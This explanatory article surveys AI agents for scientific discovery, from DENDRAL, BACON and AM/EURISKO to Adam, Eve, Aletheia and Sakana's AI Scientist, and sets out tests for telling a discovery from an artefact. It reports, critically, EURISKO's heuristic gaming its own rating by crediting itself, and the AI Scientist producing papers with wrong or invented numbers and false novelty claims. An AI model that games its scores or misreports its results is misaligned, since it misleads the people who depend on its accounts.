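# AI agents for scientific discovery: how they explore, form hypotheses and test them, and how to tell a discovery from an artefact

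## What is a scientific discovery agent, and what counts as a discovery?

A scientific discovery agent is an AI system that chooses at least some of the steps in a scientific investigation. It may decide which compound to synthesise, which measurements to compare or which line of proof to try, and what it learns from one step affects the next. Programs that automate parts of science date from the 1960s. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and some control laboratory robots. Researchers also call these agents AI scientists or autonomous research agents, and use all three names rather loosely.

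Deciding when a scientific discovery agent's output counts as a discovery is harder than describing what the agent does, and much of the confusion about these agents comes from skipping that decision.

### Exploring and discovering

The computer scientist Pat Langley, who wrote one of the early discovery programs, described what a discovery agent does in *Agents of exploration and discovery* (2021). Langley imagined robots on Venus or the ocean floor, out of contact with people for long periods, and split their work into two tasks.

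| | Exploration | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Given | An environment to traverse and describe; a mobile robot with sensors and effectors (its means of moving and acting); procedures and criteria for using them | An environment to understand scientifically; the high-level scientific objectives of the mission; observations from the environment |
| Find | A descriptive map of the environment, with features of interest | Hypotheses and models in established scientific formalisms; new observations relevant to testing them |

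"Established formalisms" are the notations that scientists in a field already use, such as equations in physics or food webs in ecology. The last entry in the table is easy to overlook, but an agent that forms a hypothesis must also collect observations that could count against it.

Each of the two tasks helps the other. Suppose the robot's map shows a patch of seafloor covered in unfamiliar material. The robot goes there because it is more likely to learn something than by taking another sample of the usual mud. If it then works out how that kind of ground behaves, it can plan quicker routes, reach more sites and collect more data.

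Outside robotics, exploration more broadly means choosing observations or hypotheses partly to learn from them, and not only because they are expected to succeed immediately. A chemist explores by testing a compound unlike any tried so far instead of a small variation on the current best, which would be more likely to work. In this sense, the loop applies equally to an agent that works entirely in software.

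Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, restated the discovery task without requiring a robot. Given scientific data, knowledge of the domain and a space of candidate categories, laws or models, the system has to find candidates that describe or explain the observations. A starting point and a set of operations for producing new candidates implicitly define the space, which is usually so large that the system needs rules of thumb to search it.

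Neither definition requires the result to be new. Bacon, Langley's own program, met the 2024 definition when it recovered the ideal gas law from data, long after physicists had found it. A definition without a novelty requirement is fine for studying how discovery works, but less helpful for judging a report that a machine has discovered something.

### Taxonomies, laws and models

Langley divides the products of science into taxonomies, descriptive laws and explanatory models. A taxonomy groups things into classes, such as acids, alkalis and salts. A descriptive law states a regularity among the classes or their properties, such as that acids react with alkalis to form salts. An explanatory model accounts for the regularity in terms of something hypothesized but unobserved, such as the tiny molecules that make up substances in atomic theory.

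Descriptive laws can also be numerical. Joseph Black's law of specific heat gives the final temperature $T$ of two bodies in contact from their masses $m$, specific heats $c$ and starting temperatures:

$$T = \frac{c_1 m_1 T_1 + c_2 m_2 T_2}{c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2}$$

Taxonomies usually come first, because laws are stated in their terms, and models usually come last. Models are also the riskiest of the three, because a model can fit the measurements and still be wrong about what produces them. Scientists widely accepted the caloric theory, which took heat to be a fluid, and later rejected it, but they kept Black's law.

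Langley's 2024 paper divides the work more finely, into eight abilities: forming taxonomies, finding qualitative laws, inducing numeric laws, formulating structural models (what a thing consists of), inferring causal models, discovering process models (how a thing changes over time), experimenting and observing, and measuring and identifying variables. Most systems until then had one or two of these.

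An observer collects the data the environment offers, while an experimenter changes some variables under control and watches the effect on others. Astronomers mostly observe and chemists mostly experiment. Observers still make choices, such as where to point a telescope or at what depth to sample a lake. The difference between observing and experimenting matters most for causal claims. X influences Y if changing X changes Y while everything else stays the same, and a controlled experiment tests this directly. Observational data can also settle causal questions under some conditions, but the argument is longer and more steps in it can be wrong. Many language-model agents have less choice than either kind of scientist, because they receive a fixed set of files and can decide only how to analyse them.

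### From assistant to agent

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for computational research, defines an agent as a system that selects the next action itself, instead of a human doing so, within at least one stage of the research. A chatbot that summarises ten papers for a biologist is an assistant, because the biologist decides what happens next. The quality of a system's output does not affect whether it is an agent. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures very accurately, but people generally choose a predictive model's problem, training data and measure of success, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

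*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind that has the usual parts of a language-model agent. Its base model, the trained language model inside the agent, is a version of Gemini. Its scaffold, the program that supplies prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of steps, uses Gemini in three roles. A Generator writes a candidate solution, a Verifier looks for flaws and a Reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves or the attempts run out.

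Tool use means that the base model can call outside programs and read their output. Aletheia can use Google Search, a web browser and Python. Without search, the model tended to invent papers to cite. After training in tool use, it mostly cited real papers, though sometimes for theorems they do not contain.

A good result can come from an agent's base model or its scaffold, so it helps to distinguish the two. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think, a simpler Gemini system with the same base model as Aletheia, 13 problems that Aletheia had handled successfully. Deep Think succeeded on 8 of them with about twice the computing power. This suggests that Aletheia's scaffold helped, although the comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only Aletheia's successes. By contrast, in *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse scientific data, four different scaffolds around one base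 model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank.

A closed loop is a cycle in which experimental results change the hypotheses, and the hypotheses determine the next experiment. Many systems iterate without doing this. For example, a program can adjust and rerun its code until a score rises, without revising any hypothesis about why it rose. Ding and colleagues call such loops mechanical. They count a loop as validated only if an outside check, such as a physical measurement, determines whether a hypothesis needs revising. Of the 24 systems they classified, nine fed results back into the next step, and only one of those, CAMEO, had a validated loop. CAMEO is a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents. These labels are rough. A second rater, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on the level of autonomy in only half of a sample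 of ten. The survey also concentrates on AI research, where few experiments involve the physical world.

Aletheia's cycle has a similar weakness, because its Verifier is Gemini checking Gemini's own output. In the strict sense, a verifier is a way of checking whether a result is right that doesn't depend on the agent's own opinion, such as a proof checker, a test program or a measurement.

### Four tests of a claimed discovery

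*TruthInsightBench* defines a discovery as a data-derived claim that others can test independently and that adds a judgment about the relationships, mechanisms, quantities or limits of the things under study. A well-supported null result qualifies. The definition suits a benchmark, which has to score claims before scientists have settled them, but it requires only that a claim be testable. King goes further and lists nine criteria for an AI scientist, separating correctness, novelty and autonomy because a system can do well on one and badly on another. For a single reported finding, the main questions are whether it is true, whether it is new to science, whether it follows from the evidence the agent had, and whether the agent came up with it itself.

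A discovery must first be true, and an agent's approval of its own work is weak evidence that it is. In December 2025 DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the agent returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended question. The error rate is out of date, because the base model was substantially weaker than its successor of a few weeks later, but misreading a question in a way that makes it easier is a more lasting problem.

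In the empirical sciences, a false finding is often an artefact: a reported finding that the procedure produced and the world did not. Chance alone can produce one. An agent that tests 1,000 irrelevant variables at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about 50 "significant" results with nothing behind them. If it reports only the most striking, the reader cannot tell, which is why King wants the whole search to count when anyone weighs the evidence, and not just the final analysis. Misread measurements, leaked answers and flawed scores also produce artefacts. (Langley uses "artifact" for any machine that people build, and Ding and colleagues use it for released code and logs. Neither sense implies an error.)

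A correct result may not be new. Aletheia found a correct counterexample for Erdős problem 397, and so did another AI effort using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem then turned out to match one from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. A proof checker could not have caught this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the problem has already been solved. Feng and colleagues found it harder to search for earlier solutions than to check the mathematics, and their count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to four as the search went on. Software that checks novelty also needs testing. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) provides a way to test it by rewording 95 published papers into 380 proposals that look new and seeing whether the software recognises them.

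A discovery must also follow from the evidence, and a claim can be true and new without doing so. An agent's conclusion has evidence grounding if it changes when someone removes or reverses the evidence for it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test of this with biological data, in which agents responded more to reversed evidence once the researchers had hidden the gene names. When the names were visible, the agents probably fell back on what they already knew about those genes, even though they were able to analyse the data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of their recorded runs on problems that called for testing hypotheses. Grounding matters even when the answer is right, because on a question that nobody has answered yet, the agent has nothing to recall and only the data to go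 on.

It can also be unclear whether a discovery belongs to the AI system, its users or the people whose work it was trained on. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes systems that solved research problems by translating a published proof, along with its terminology and notation, without citing it. Feng and colleagues call the more insidious form of this "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and saw no direct copying in the solutions that it had rediscovered, but nobody can tell from such logs what a model absorbed in training. Users' contributions can be hard to assess too. When OpenAI announced solutions to several problems from First Proof, a set of research questions whose answers mathematicians had held back, it acknowledged human guidance but did not say what it was. King would give an AI system substantive credit only with evidence that it supplied the essential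 hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened otherwise. Applying this test without a full record of who contributed what would be guesswork.

Whether a result is new is a separate question from whether it is the agent's own work. If a user types in an unpublished idea and the agent works it out, the result may be new to science without being the agent's. An agent might also find, unaided, a proof published in 1981, which would be its own work but not new. A community wiki on AI and the Erdős problems records both novelty and ownership for each result. Going by the counts in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which run to June 2026, comparable earlier work existed for about half of the results with no significant human contribution.

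A finding can pass all four tests and still be trivial. Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problem 652 and to parts of problems 654 and 1040 were correct, apparently new, and produced without essential human help. Feng and colleagues still put them at the lowest of five levels of significance, alongside olympiad questions and exercises for doctoral students. They suspect such problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their scale rates significance separately from autonomy. They leave the rating to mathematicians who work on the topic, because an outsider may be unable to tell a major advance from a trivial result, even when the proof has been formally verified.

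## How did machines make discoveries before language models?

Before language models, most discovery programs worked by search. Programmers defined a space of candidate hypotheses, such as molecules, equations or pairings of genes with enzymes, and the program searched it for candidates that fitted the evidence, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to try next. People could often trace a result back to the rule that produced it, so they could argue in some detail about how much the program had contributed to a discovery.

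### DENDRAL

Joshua Lederberg, Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues began DENDRAL at Stanford University in 1965. Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined. A mass spectrometer helps by breaking the molecule into charged fragments and recording their masses. DENDRAL took the chemical formula and the masses, and looked for a structure that would produce those masses.

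DENDRAL's generator could list every structure that a formula allows, without repeats. The formula C₁₀H₂₂ has 75 possible structures and C₂₀H₄₂ has 366,319, so a planning program first used the measured spectrum to rule out whole families of structures. A predictor then worked out the expected spectrum of each remaining candidate from rules about how molecules break, and DENDRAL rejected or marked down candidates whose expected spectrum didn't match the measured one.

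A ketone, for example, has an oxygen atom attached to one of the inner carbons of a chain, and it tends to break on either side of that carbon. Suppose the formula is C₈H₁₆O and the chain has no branches. If the oxygen is on the second carbon, the two fragments that contain it have masses of 43 and 113. If it is on the third, the masses are 57 and 99, and if it is on the fourth, they are 71 and 85. A spectrum with strong peaks at 57 and 99 therefore points to the third carbon. Some branched molecules give the same pair of masses, so DENDRAL needed more rules, or other kinds of data, to tell them apart.

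An exhaustive generator always lists the correct structure if the formula and the constraints are right. But a wrong rule about fragmentation could still eliminate that structure, and chemists originally supplied the rules. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from the spectra of known molecules. It found new rules for a family of steroids, and the team published the rules in a chemistry journal in 1976.

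### BACON

BACON, which Langley began in the late 1970s, searched for numerical laws. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, define their ratio and examine it.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product and examine it.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

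The program treats each new ratio or product like any other column of data, so it can build products of ratios, ratios of products and so on.

One version, BACON.3, rediscovered Kepler's third law from figures for six planets. $D$ is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and $s$ is the number of degrees it travels around the Sun per day. BACON.3 had obtained $s$ by fitting a straight line to each planet's angle over time. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, reprints the numbers:

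| | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.387 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 1.524 | 5.199 | 9.539 |
| $s$ | 4.091 | 1.600 | 0.986 | 0.524 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| $Ds$ | 1.584 | 1.158 | 0.986 | 0.798 | 0.432 | 0.319 |
| $D^2s$ | 0.613 | 0.839 | 0.986 | 1.217 | 2.247 | 3.044 |
| $D^3s^2$ | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

(Heeffer's copy labels the last set of numbers $D^3s$, but they are the values of $D^3s^2$.)

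From Mercury to Saturn, $D$ rises and $s$ falls, so the program multiplies them. The product $Ds$ still falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies by $D$ again and gets $D^2s$, which rises with $D$. Dividing $D^2s$ by $D$ would only give back $Ds$, so the program compares the two products instead. $Ds$ falls as $D^2s$ rises, so it multiplies them and gets $D^3s^2$, which is 0.971 for every planet. The rule for constants then applies and the search stops. A planet covers 360 degrees in one period $P$, so $s = 360/P$, and a constant $D^3s^2$ means that $D^3/P^2$ is also constant, which is Kepler's third law.

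Real measurements are never exactly constant, so someone has to decide how much variation to allow. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program with an explicit test of whether every value lies within a set percentage of the mean. If the search fails, their version loosens the tolerance and tries again, so it will "inevitably" find some relationship in every data set. This is useful when there is a law to find, but likely to produce artefacts when there isn't. On 27 noisy data points generated from the ideal gas law, the rebuilt BACON predicted the true volumes about ten times more accurately than PySR, a modern equation-finding program. PySR did better on larger and more complicated problems.

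Heeffer's main complaint is that people had already done much of the work by choosing BACON's data. The first version of the program found Kepler's law from three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. A quadratic fits these equally well:

$$P = \frac{11}{60}D^2 + \frac{17}{12}D - \frac{6}{10}$$

Kepler's law predicts a period of 64 for a fourth planet at distance 16, while the quadratic predicts 69, so another observation would distinguish between them. With only the three planets, BACON arrived at Kepler's law because its rules favour ratios and products.

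The law of refraction is a more serious case. When light passes from air into water, the sines of its angles on the two sides are in a fixed ratio. One version of BACON found this law after its programmers had told it to look at sines, which is most of the discovery. Heeffer also checked what BACON could have found from the data that scientists before Kepler relied on, a table that Ptolemy compiled in the second century. For air and water, all eight entries exactly fit $r = 0.825i - 0.0025i^2$, where $i$ is the angle in air and $r$ the angle in water, but this is the wrong law. According to Heeffer, Ptolemy followed an old practice in astronomy and adjusted the figures so that they grew by steadily shrinking steps. A program that looked for patterns in the table would therefore have found the result of his adjustment instead of the law of refraction.

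Heeffer is right that Kepler didn't work this way. Kepler started with ideas about geometry and musical harmony and then compared them with observations. But some people do work like BACON when given the same clean table. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's law, using heuristics similar to BACON's. The experiment supports BACON as an account of finding a pattern once someone has chosen the columns, but it doesn't show that BACON explains Kepler's discovery.

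BACON could also introduce quantities that nobody had measured. In simulated heat experiments, it varied the substances, but the names "water" and "mercury" couldn't go into an equation. So it gave each substance a number, calculated from one set of results, and tested whether the number also worked in other combinations. The numbers did work, and they were the specific heats in Black's law, with mercury at 0.0332 if water is 1.

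Its experiments were much less clever, because it tried every combination of the values its users supplied. FAHRENHEIT, a successor by Jan Zytkow, chose some measurements based on earlier ones. After finding a law, it kept doubling the size of its steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap to find where. In one case it mixed 5 kg of mercury with 0.1 kg of water at 30°C, and found that the law held only if the mercury started between −18°C and 142°C. FAHRENHEIT had no concept of ice or steam, but under the law, mercury starting at those two temperatures would bring the mixture to about 0°C and 100°C, where water freezes and boils.

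### AM, EURISKO and the 1984 dispute

Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician) invented mathematical concepts instead of explaining measurements, and it decided which concepts were worth developing. According to Langley and Zytkow, it began with about 100 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and made new ones by generalising, specialising and combining them. It used a few hundred heuristics to estimate how interesting each concept was and to suggest what to do with it. AM kept these suggestions on a ranked list, with reasons for each, and always worked on the top one.

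In one run, AM tested whether random pairs of lists were equal and found that they almost never were. One heuristic was to treat a concept with so few examples as too narrow and generalise it. AM reached numbers through a looser version of equality, which counted two lists as the same if they had the same length. From there it reached multiplication and then divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and numbers with very few divisors include the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

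None of this was new to mathematics, and AM's later ideas were mostly dull. Lenat thought this was because heuristics written for sets were less useful for numbers. So he built EURISKO, which could also modify its own heuristics and score them by how useful they had been. In 1981 it helped him win a national space-battle game tournament by designing an unusual fleet. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO about 40 per cent.

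EURISKO also produced an early example of a program gaming its own score. One of its new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat's group found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries.

The dispute about AM peaked in 1984, when Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna's *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* compared Lenat's general description of the program with the detailed account of how it ran. Lenat had described a simple, uniform way of applying general heuristics, but the detailed account showed that important steps depended on special procedures, and some rules seemed designed to produce a particular discovery. Ritchie and Hanna questioned where the credit for AM's results belonged. They also argued that a program's impressive output gives other researchers little to build on if nobody can tell which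 ideas made it work.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, which defended the research but gave much of the credit to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. Lisp is close to the mathematics of functions, so many small changes to a short Lisp program produce another meaningful piece of mathematics. For example, the Lisp definition of list equality checks that the first items match and then does the same for the rest of each list. Deleting the check on the items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. Heuristics were much longer programs, and random edits to them usually produced nonsense, so EURISKO needed a new way of writing heuristics before it could change them usefully.

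This reply is a large concession. AM did carry out the steps, and nobody had given it the definition of a prime number. But Lenat had chosen both the rules for judging the results and a language in which a few edits could produce interesting mathematics. A person also had to recognise which of AM's concepts were important.

### Adam and the yeast genes

Ross King and colleagues connected this kind of search to a laboratory. Their 2004 paper, *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, described a system that proposed what yeast genes do and tested its proposals by growing yeast. Yeast makes certain amino acids through a chain of reactions, each needing an enzyme encoded by genes. Deleting a gene can break the chain and stop the yeast growing. Adding a chemical normally made after the break lets it grow again, but adding one made before the break doesn't.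 Each hypothesis about the missing enzyme therefore predicts which chemicals will restore growth.

The team already knew the answers, so this tested whether the robot could rediscover them. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight genes and nine chemicals. The robot could add the chemicals singly or in pairs, which allowed 45 experiments per gene and 360 in all. The chemicals' relative prices ranged from 10 to 9,375. For five of the genes, no available experiment could narrow the answer to a single enzyme.

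The program chose the experiment that would minimise the expected total cost of reaching an answer, weighing the price of each test against how many hypotheses it was likely to eliminate. If four of eight equally likely hypotheses predict growth, either result eliminates half of them. If only one predicts growth, the test will probably eliminate just that one, and may be poor value even if it is cheap. King and colleagues found that their method cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with human performance.

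People still had to help run the 2004 system. Adam, a fully automated successor, repeated the task with slightly better results and then moved on to questions whose answers its builders didn't know. It looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which yeast appears to have but whose genes nobody has identified. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 study, Adam searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for orphan enzymes that should affect growth. It then looked up genes for the same type of enzyme in other organisms, searched for yeast genes with similar sequences, and proposed that those genes encode the orphan enzyme.

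Adam's database contained only one gene for a particular enzyme in the production of lysine, and that gene came from a rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam formed three hypotheses, one for each gene. To test each hypothesis, it grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, with and without a chemical from a nearby reaction, and repeated each combination 24 times. If the hypothesis was right, the chemical would affect the two strains differently.

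Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Its builders then searched the literature and found that five of the 18 were already well supported. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Another hypothesis was probably wrong. The builders reported the remaining 12 as new and confirmed.

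The strength of Adam's statistical evidence did not reliably indicate which hypotheses were wrong. The hypothesis that was probably wrong, about the gene BCY1, had some of the strongest evidence, with all 11 chemicals producing the predicted kind of difference. The differences were real, but BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain them. Adam's model did not include control mechanisms, so it could not produce that explanation. A hypothesis about another gene, MEU1, failed the threshold although the literature shows that it was correct.

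People checked only the three genes for the lysine enzyme more directly. They purified the proteins and found that all three had the predicted activity, then deleted the genes in pairs and got results consistent with this. A database already listed one of the three as a gene for the enzyme. For the rest of the 12, the evidence still came from Adam's growth experiments.

Adam produced and tested the individual hypotheses without help, but the University of Cambridge credits the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir with helping to build the metabolic model and designing the basic form of the experiments. Adam's builders described the resulting knowledge as "of a modest kind", though not trivial. King conceded that human biologists would probably have been more cost-effective, according to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*.

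### Eve and the 2026 Chalmers system

King's next robot, Eve, was built for drug discovery. It tested a sample of compounds, fitted a model to the results and used the model to choose what to test next. In 2015 its builders reported that TNP-470, a compound studied as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite.

In September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a new version of Eve that uses language models. The press release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes a closed-loop laboratory that needs minimal human intervention. The paper behind it, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), is more restrained and explains that the hypotheses came mainly from logic and statistics, as Adam's had. A program searched about 60,000 facts about yeast for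 patterns, and a regression linked the patterns to amino acid levels inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that yeast with less arginine is more resistant to caffeine.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then turned selected hypotheses into experiments. One agent wrote several plans, another picked the best, and a third converted it to a format the laboratory software could read. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that ordinary rule-based programs could have done some of this, but would have taken longer to develop.

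They checked nine hypotheses, one of them against data they already had. Three correctly predicted the effect on the yeast's resistance. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate gave partial protection against formic acid. For three others, there was a clear effect in the opposite direction to the prediction, and the remaining three were inconclusive. The predictions got the direction right in half of the six clear results, which is what chance would produce, although six is too few to say much about the method.

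The evidence for the explanations was weaker. Each hypothesis assumed that adding a substance would raise its level inside the cell, and that the higher level would change resistance. Only the arginine result supported both steps. Glutamate didn't clearly build up in the cells, and the level of aminoadipate moved in the wrong direction. As a control in each of the first seven experiments, the team also added a second amino acid that the model had not linked to the trait, and it significantly affected growth every time. Such effects seem to be common, so finding one is weak evidence that the system can pick out the relevant substances.

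The aminoadipate result is still interesting because it came from a closed loop. After the prediction about glutamate and formic acid failed, an analysis of the chemicals in the tested cells suggested trying aminoadipate next. Brunnsåker and colleagues report its protective effect as new. They also note that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, so the apparent protection might arise partly because growth could not fall much further.

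People set the scope of the research and reviewed each plan for safety. They also prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates by hand, and carried files between machines that weren't on the same network.

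## How is a language-model scientist put together?

In the 2026 version of Eve, logic and statistics supplied most of the hypotheses, and a language model turned them into experimental plans. In a language-model scientist, the base model does nearly all of the work. It proposes the idea, writes the code, interprets the results and drafts the paper. The scaffold controls what information the base model receives at each step and what happens when something fails.

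### The usual parts

Most of these systems combine the same few components, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

| Component | What it contributes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Literature retrieval | Related work, citations and a check on whether an idea is new | Keyword searches miss close matches, and journals rarely publish failed attempts or practical know-how |
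| Code and tool execution | Real results, which a model can't get just by writing text | Code can run without errors and still test the wrong thing |
| Separate roles | Instructions and context suited to each step | Mistakes in an early step carry over to later ones |
| Critic | A second look at ideas, code and text | It may have the same blind spots as the base model |
| Memory | A record of earlier attempts to build on | Old conclusions can bias new attempts |
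| Laboratory hardware (in a minority of systems) | Measurements of the physical world | Experiments are slow, and their results still need interpreting |

The critic needs the most caution because, like Aletheia's Verifier, it is usually a language model and not an independent check. Ding and colleagues report that the builders of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own judge. A critic also has to choose among ideas that the base model has already produced. Bisht and colleagues argue that if training has made unusual ideas rare, re-ranking won't bring them back. They cite a measurement in which the base model affected task success far more than the scaffold did.

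They conclude more broadly that these systems are useful collaborators but not autonomous natural scientists, partly because a person has usually picked the problem before the scaffold starts. They exempt mathematics, because a proof assistant can find an error within seconds. Some systems are openly collaborative, such as Google's AI co-scientist, which develops hypotheses under a scientist's guidance.

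Outsiders often can't check what the components did in a particular run. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38 per cent had reported any method for checking novelty.

### The first AI Scientist

The best-known complete pipeline is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana introduced in 2024. It does research in machine learning, where most experiments need only a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes the system's first two versions.

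The first version needs its user to supply a template, which is working code for a simple experiment such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The base model then proposes ideas by varying those already in an archive. Each idea has a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the system searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work.

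It then runs up to five experiments in sequence, using a coding assistant called Aider to edit the template. If the code crashes, Aider gets the error message and can try up to four more times. The system keeps notes on each experiment, writes a paper from the notes and plots, and searches for citations. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran this version independently for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Their topic was reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied a template, a small set of film ratings and two seed ideas, and the system added ten ideas of its own. It marked all twelve as novel, although both seed ideas came from existing work and one of its own was micro-batching, a well-known training technique.

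Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. Some that did run gave misleading results. One seed idea was a variation on cross-validation, which tests a model by repeatedly holding back a different part of the data. The variation saves energy by adjusting the number of parts. The system planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code left the number at 2, and it didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The code ran without crashing but produced an artefact. The new method appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

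Four of the seven papers the system wrote contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of an energy-efficient algorithm, although memory use had gone up. The automated reviewer rejected all seven, often for sensible reasons such as the use of a single small dataset, but it missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine out of ten papers by human researchers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

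Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but were impressed that each one cost about $6 and took 3.5 hours of human work. They tested one dataset and one template, and their model dates from May 2024, so the rate of coding errors is out of date. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), who built a successor at Sakana, summarise these criticisms in *The Agentic Scientist* without disputing them.

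### A tree of experiments

In the first version of *The AI Scientist*, each code change built directly on the previous one, and its developers found that this made the experiments short-sighted. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) replaced this sequence with a branching search. It also writes its own starting code, so it doesn't need a template, and it can search the literature while it is still forming an idea.

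Its experiments go through four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one part at a time to see how much it matters. Each stage has its own tree, where each node is one experiment with its plan, code, results and plots.

The base model writes the plan and code for a node, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system also marks the node as buggy if a label is missing or a chart is misleading. In each round the system picks several nodes and gives each a child node. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise a language model picks the most promising working node, based on its measured performance, how its training went and the quality of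 its plots.

One real run was about shortcuts in image recognition. If most of the sevens in a set of training images are red, a network may learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape. The idea was to slow learning in the parts of the network that pick up such shortcuts first. The run began with coloured digits and later added photographs of faces and birds. The following tree is invented, but it uses the same topic and follows the system's rules. It starts in the third stage, from a tuned script for the digits.

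| Node | Built from | What happens | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuned script | Adds the faces, then crashes | Buggy | Repaired as D |
| B | Tuned script | Adds the birds and runs, but a plot has no labels | Buggy | Dropped |
| C | Tuned script | Balances the colours among the digits and runs | Working | Refined as E |
| D | A | Runs on digits and faces | Working | Starts the fourth stage |
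| E | C | Runs on digits, with slightly better accuracy | Working | Dropped |

When the computing budget for the stage runs out, a language model compares B, D and E, the nodes at the ends of the branches. It chooses D, perhaps because D covers two kinds of image, and every ablation in the fourth stage builds on D. The system never deletes B and might have repaired it with more time, but the test on birds is lost because of a missing label.

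The system counts a node as working if it ran and produced readable plots. The mistake in the cross-validation experiment would have passed both checks, although in the version Lu and colleagues describe, another model also criticises the code. At the end of each stage, the system repeats the best experiment with different random seeds, which helps to show whether the result was luck. Repeating the experiment doesn't correct for having chosen the one with the most flattering result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, an audit of AI scientist systems, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this kind of selection, along with poorly chosen benchmarks, leaked data and misused metrics.

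### The write-up and the Automated Reviewer

The second version drafts the whole paper in one pass and then revises it several times. A formatting checker looks for errors in the document, and the image-reading model checks that the captions match the figures. The full process takes between several hours and more than 15 hours.

The Automated Reviewer then produces five reviews with OpenAI's o4-mini, and the model combines them into a decision, like the chair of a conference committee. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent. Two human committees at another conference, NeurIPS, agreed with each other equally well by this measure in 2021.

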